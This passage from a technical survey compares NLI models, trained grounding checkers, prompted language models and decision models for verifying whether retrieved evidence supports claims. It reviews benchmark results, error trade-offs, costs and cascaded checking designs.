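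MiniCheck's training data combined about 14,000 examples from the two methods with 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on the paper's benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost. If a claim has several source documents, MiniCheck takes the highest score among them. This assumes that a single document is enough to support the claim, which is a weaker assumption than that a single sentence is enough.

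MiniCheck has two labels, supported and unsupported. The unsupported label covers both contradiction and neutral because contradictions were rare in its data. A checker built on MiniCheck therefore needs a second model to distinguish "refute" from "not enough evidence".

### What a prompted language model sees

A prompted language model can read the claim and every retrieved sentence together, along with titles, dates and instructions. It can use the dates to explain why two museum prices differ, and it can choose "not enough evidence" directly. In 2026 several companies also released decision models, such as Jev, which answer a question by returning probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of text.

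Giving a model more context does not guarantee that it will use it well. *When Scale Meets Diversity*, a study of multilingual fact-checking, found that large language models had systematic difficulty using the evidence and favored the more common verdicts. In Cherif's benchmark, a language-model judge was one of the three detectors whose scores ran in the wrong direction.

### Standings on LLM-AggreFact

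The main benchmark for this task is LLM-AggreFact, which grew out of the MiniCheck work. It combines 11 datasets in which experts labeled whether a document supports a claim, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The score is balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets. The first four rows below are results for models from 2023 and 2024, as listed in *ThinknCheck* (2026). The leaderboard scores are from 15 November 2026, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

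| System | Type | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted language model | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Grounding checker | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck-1B | Grounding checker that reasons first | 78.1% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 78.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% |
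| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 78.7% |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |

The five decision models are the leaderboard's top five. They score within one point of each other, and GauntletScore's 95% interval is two points wide, so their order means little. Progress since 2024 has also been slow, possibly in part because of the benchmark itself. On ExpertQA, one of its 11 datasets, the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%.

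Small trained models have performed about as well as much larger ones. ThinknCheck-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, writes out its reasoning before it answers; a version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5%. In biomedicine, *Med-V1* (2026) found that models from Llama 3.3 to GPT-5 had average accuracies between 0.717 and 0.736, and that its own small model, trained on synthetic data, was in the same range. But training on general text does not always carry over. The scores in *ThinknCheck* imply that MiniCheck-7B got 50% on SciFact, no better than guessing.

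None of these figures is for an ordinary three-label NLI model. The nearest evidence is that *MiniCheck* beat earlier specialized checkers, including AlignScore, by 4 to 10 points. LLM-AggreFact also can't measure how well a checker separates refuted claims from those without enough evidence, because it labels both as unsupported.

Splitting the text being checked still helps some of the best systems. In one dataset, each claim is a summary several sentences long, usually with at most one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when given each summary whole. Hobbs and Hinson examined 15 summaries that only GauntletScore got right and attributed eight of those successes to checking one sentence at a time. On WICE, GauntletScore was too strict and accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the component model accepted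 88%.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model from OpenAI, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Their balanced accuracies were too close to separate, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but they made different errors. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 28. The published figures imply that Astra also accepted fewer of the supported claims, about 73% compared with 82% for Jev.

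A company that wants to stop invented statements would therefore prefer Astra, and one that wants few false alarms would prefer Jev. A developer choosing between an NLI model, a trained grounding checker and a language model likewise needs both error rates, not just the average.

### NLI, trained checkers and a judge on the same sentences

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, ran all the main approaches on identical inputs, with nli-deberta-v3-large as the NLI model and a prompted 14-billion-parameter language model as the judge. Bouke's own detector, which needs no training, measures how much the source raises the probability that a language model assigns to each sentence of an answer. If the source makes little difference, the sentence probably didn't come from it.

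The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method for finding unsupported sentences. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions of data, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI, highest of five chunks | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| Training-free detector | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
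| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted language model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The RAGTruth results help to separate two advantages of the trained checkers: better training and the ability to use the full context. When AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the same five chunks as the NLI model and kept the highest score, they reached 0.765 and 0.792, so better training added 4 to 7 points. Reading the full context at once added another 3 or 4 points for each, whereas the NLI model did better with chunks.

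On RAGTruth, the NLI score alone had an AUROC of 0.721, and a small classifier trained to combine it with Bouke's measurements reached 0.793. The same measurements did not improve the language model or MiniCheck with the full context. NLI scores evidently leave out information that the stronger methods already use. But Bouke's chunks could be several hundred tokens long, and the NLI model's result might have been different with single sentences.

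### When part of the proof is missing

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested whether checkers notice that evidence is incomplete. They collected 1,625 supported statements that each need several pieces of evidence, typically three or four. The statements came from WICE, from a set of school science facts called EntailmentBank, and from two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A language model turned each question and its answer into a statement.

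Each statement appeared with four kinds of evidence: the complete proof, the complete proof plus irrelevant text, part of the proof, and a mostly uninformative selection. The checker had to answer "entailment" or "not entailment". The table shows how often it was right with complete evidence and with partial evidence.

| Checker | EntailmentBank | WICE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
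| NLI (DeBERTa-xlarge) | 87% / 79% | 55% / 96% | 82% / 90% | 48% / 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% / 19% | 87% / 28% | 83% / 55% | 40% / 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% / 17% | 83% / 67% | 87% / 65% | 48% / 87% |
| GPT-4o | 97% / 34% | 68% / 85% | 82% / 75% | 48% / 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% / 68% | 44% / 97% | 67% / 95% | 31% / 98% |

The NLI model's entailment predictions had a precision of 84% to 97% across the four datasets, but it found only about half of the supported statements in WICE and MuSiQue. GPT-4o was less precise, at 64% to 88%, but had higher recall. Their average F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.76 for the NLI model and 0.75 for GPT-4o.

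Cheng and colleagues concluded that language models use memorized knowledge to fill gaps in the evidence. One example is the claim that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Its proof has three parts: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth, a hemisphere is a kind of place, and a place has the most sunlight in summer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still answered "entailment" when given only the first part.

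Some of these errors are debatable. If the evidence omits only that a hemisphere is a kind of place, most readers would supply that fact themselves, and the PASCAL definition of entailment allows them to. But Claude 3 Sonnet also accepted the statement when the evidence was just three definitions of sunlight and daylight, most likely from memory. The pattern across datasets is consistent with this, since language models accepted partial evidence most often for school science, which their training covers well, and least often for MuSiQue's obscure combinations of facts.

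The conclusion doesn't hold for every language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as cautious as the NLI model, and all the models tested are now old. The prompt also matters. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to check explicitly whether the evidence was complete, its accuracy on partial evidence from EntailmentBank rose from 34% to 63%, but its accuracy on complete evidence fell from 97% to 88%. Showing language models the NLI model's prediction also made them better at rejecting partial evidence and worse at accepting complete evidence.

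Irrelevant text affected accuracy less than missing text did. It usually changed accuracy by only a few points, though a second, larger NLI model dropped from 44% to 27% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue has the longest passages of the four datasets, so the input may have been too long for that model.

Cheng and colleagues also tested ways of searching for the missing evidence. Splitting the statement into facts before searching rarely helped, presumably because the facts add no information to the statement. When a language model guessed which premises a proof would need, the search worked better for the two question sets but worse for WICE.

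### Why another NLI checker did the opposite

Applying the same scoring to both removes much of the apparent conflict between these cautious results and those of *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, where the NLI checker almost never answered "not enough evidence".

When the only possible answers are "entailment" and "not entailment", a checker that wrongly refutes a claim lacking evidence is scored as correct. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, the checker correctly identified 47 and wrongly refuted 531. Under Cheng and colleagues' scoring, both groups would count as correct, which raises the checker's accuracy on these claims from 5% to 56%. Their test does not measure false contradictions, which may have been just as common in it.

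The aggregation rule accounts for much of the remaining difference. The ratio of entailment to contradiction ignores the neutral probability, so it can label a pair "support" even when the pair is 97% neutral, whereas taking the most probable label gives "not entailment".

Choosing the label with the largest total would have corrected the roughly 600 errors in which neutral had over 90% of the weighted probability, bringing recall to at least 59%. But irrelevant sentences would often outweigh a single supporting one, so the checker would miss many supported claims, much as the NLI model did on WICE.

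The ratio and the difference in scoring therefore explain most of the conflict, and the pair model is not necessarily at fault. The remaining errors may come from the clinical text or from wrong pair scores. Running both rules on the same claims would show how much each contributes, but neither study did this.

### The Semantic Illusion

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) is sometimes read as showing that NLI fails on real hallucinations. Its main result is a false-positive rate (the share of faithful answers that a detector flags) of 50% to 100% on three datasets of real errors, compared with 7% for GPT-4. For most of the detectors, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations before counting false positives.

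The 50% to 100% range belongs to an average of three scores, only one of which comes from NLI. The other two compare the meanings of whole texts and of individual words. On one of the datasets, HaluEval, Sinha also tested detectors separately:

| Detector | Method | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI embeddings | Similarity of meaning | 95% | 100% |
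| BGE reranker | Relevance | 95% | 99% |
| Attention analysis | Attention to the source | 99% | 100% |
| BART-large-MNLI | NLI | 94% | 100% |
| DeBERTa-v3 and BART combined | NLI | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted language model | 67% | 7% |

The "GPT-4" in the headline was GPT-4o mini, and it missed a third of the hallucinations. Flagging 95% of answers at random would give a false-positive rate of 95%, so the embeddings' rate of 100% is only slightly worse than chance, and the NLI models' 57% is much better. The two combined NLI models had a balanced accuracy of about 68%, against 80% for GPT-4o mini. The language model was clearly better, but comparing only the false-positive rates, 57% and 7%, exaggerates the difference. Sinha estimated that embeddings would still flag 78% of faithful answers if they had to catch only 67% of hallucinations. There is no such estimate for the NLI models.

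BART still performed poorly, and the test design may have contributed. Sinha used whole documents as premises and scored each answer by its least supported sentence, so one wrongly low entailment score could get a faithful answer flagged. The test doesn't show how the same model would perform with single evidence sentences as premises.

For the fourth dataset, Sinha made synthetic hallucinations by pairing each document with an answer to a different question. The combined score detected 96% of them without a false alarm. Such an answer usually has little to do with the document, so comparing topics is enough to reject it. Real language models write about the right topic but get a detail wrong. The average scores for hallucinations and faithful answers were 0.49 and 0.11 on the synthetic data, compared with 0.33 and 0.30 on HaluEval.

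### What each method costs

Sentence-pair scoring uses a small model many times. Suppose an answer contains ten claims with three parts each, and there are 30 evidence sentences. An NLI checker has to score 10 × 3 × 30 = 900 pairs. At 50 tokens per pair, that is 45,000 tokens. We can estimate the computation by multiplying tokens by the number of parameters, which for a large DeBERTa model is about 0.4 billion:

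45,000 × 0.4 billion = 18 trillion

A language model with 14 billion parameters might need ten prompts of 800 tokens, one for each claim. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 112 trillion, six times the NLI total. If the model checked all ten claims in one prompt of 1,000 tokens, the total would be 14 trillion, less than for NLI. Sentence-pair scoring therefore doesn't always take less compute, particularly after claim decomposition.

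In Bouke's comparison, the prompted language model needed about 20,400 billion operations per sentence. MiniCheck needed about 700 billion, or about 3.5% as many, and was nearly as accurate on RAGTruth.

When the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard was published in 2024, checking the whole benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and about $1 with a small model. In late 2026, Do Rosario and Atef calculated a cost of $8.93 per thousand claims for GPT-6 Astra and less than five cents for Jev. At Jev's price, saving money is a weak reason to choose NLI over a decision model. A better reason may be the ability to run the checker on one's own computers, without sending documents to another company.

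### Repeatability and tracing a verdict

An NLI model stored on a developer's own machine gives practically the same scores for the same pair every time. A language model run locally can be nearly as repeatable, but companies can change or withdraw the models they host. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that this may make an exact rerun of their test impossible. When Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev twice on the same claims, its balanced accuracy was 72.4% and 73.3%, a larger difference than the one between Jev and Astra.

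Switching language models can change the results far more. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had three models judge the same 916 answers after a program had rewritten their unsupported claims. Qwen flagged hallucinations in 65% of the answers, Llama in 71% and Gemma in 98%.

Their claim checker, a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, also illustrates that language models need carefully chosen thresholds. It ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88 against human labels. But at a threshold of 0.5, 60% of the claims it flagged as unsupported did not overlap any error the annotators marked.

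A maximum entailment score identifies a single evidence sentence, while MiniCheck's score identifies a document or chunk, which takes longer to read. A language model can quote a sentence, but it generates the quotation too, and the quoted sentence may not be what determined its verdict. Bouke's detector identifies the chunk whose removal most reduces a sentence's probability. Three annotators judged that this chunk at least partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of 120 cases.

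An NLI model is also less prone to relying on memory instead of the evidence, but it can still do so because it was pretrained on large amounts of text, and it can guess labels from the wording of a claim. Every statement in Cheng and colleagues' test was supported by its full evidence, so answering from memory would mostly have led models to accept claims wrongly. With a false claim, a language model could reach the right verdict from memory without using the evidence. This error would show up only when a source disagreed with what the model had learned, for example by listing a museum's new price.

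### When NLI can go first

A fast first pass is easiest to defend if it settles only clearly supported claims and sends the rest to a stronger checker. GauntletScore works this way with two fast decision models. Together they settled 5,911 of the benchmark's 29,320 claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because 78% of the benchmark's claims were supported. If we assume that every settled verdict was "supported", the models wrongly passed 74 of the 6,488 unsupported claims, or about 1%, which is a more useful figure. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they have released its verdict on every claim.

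Do Rosario and Atef tried a different first pass, in which Jev classified the claims it was confident were supported or unsupported, and Astra classified the rest. Balanced accuracy was 74.1% at a cost of $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of the cost of using Astra for everything. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so the saving did not depend on Jev's confidence. The confidence scores were more useful for avoiding accepting unsupported claims. Among the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported ones, compared with 23.2% overall.

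Neither experiment used an NLI model, so a developer who wants to run NLI first needs evidence from the intended application. The developer should mainly measure how many unsupported claims the NLI model accepts, because those claims never reach the second checker. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the NLI model accepts 500 claims, 10 of them wrongly. Then 98% of the accepted claims are supported, but the system can catch at most 90% of the unsupported claims.

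The test set also has to be large enough. If the first pass accepts none of 30 unsupported claims, its true error rate could still be about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 unsupported claims without a mistake. These claims should include realistic errors, since almost any detector would do well on swapped answers.

The first pass should not be used to refute claims or to conclude that evidence is missing. Most of the contradictions that NLI models predicted on RefNLI were false, and a low maximum entailment score may only mean that it takes two sentences together to prove the claim. Giving the NLI model a veto is even worse, at least with an aggregation rule like the ratio, since the fusion rule tested in November 2026 lowered macro-F1 for all three language models.
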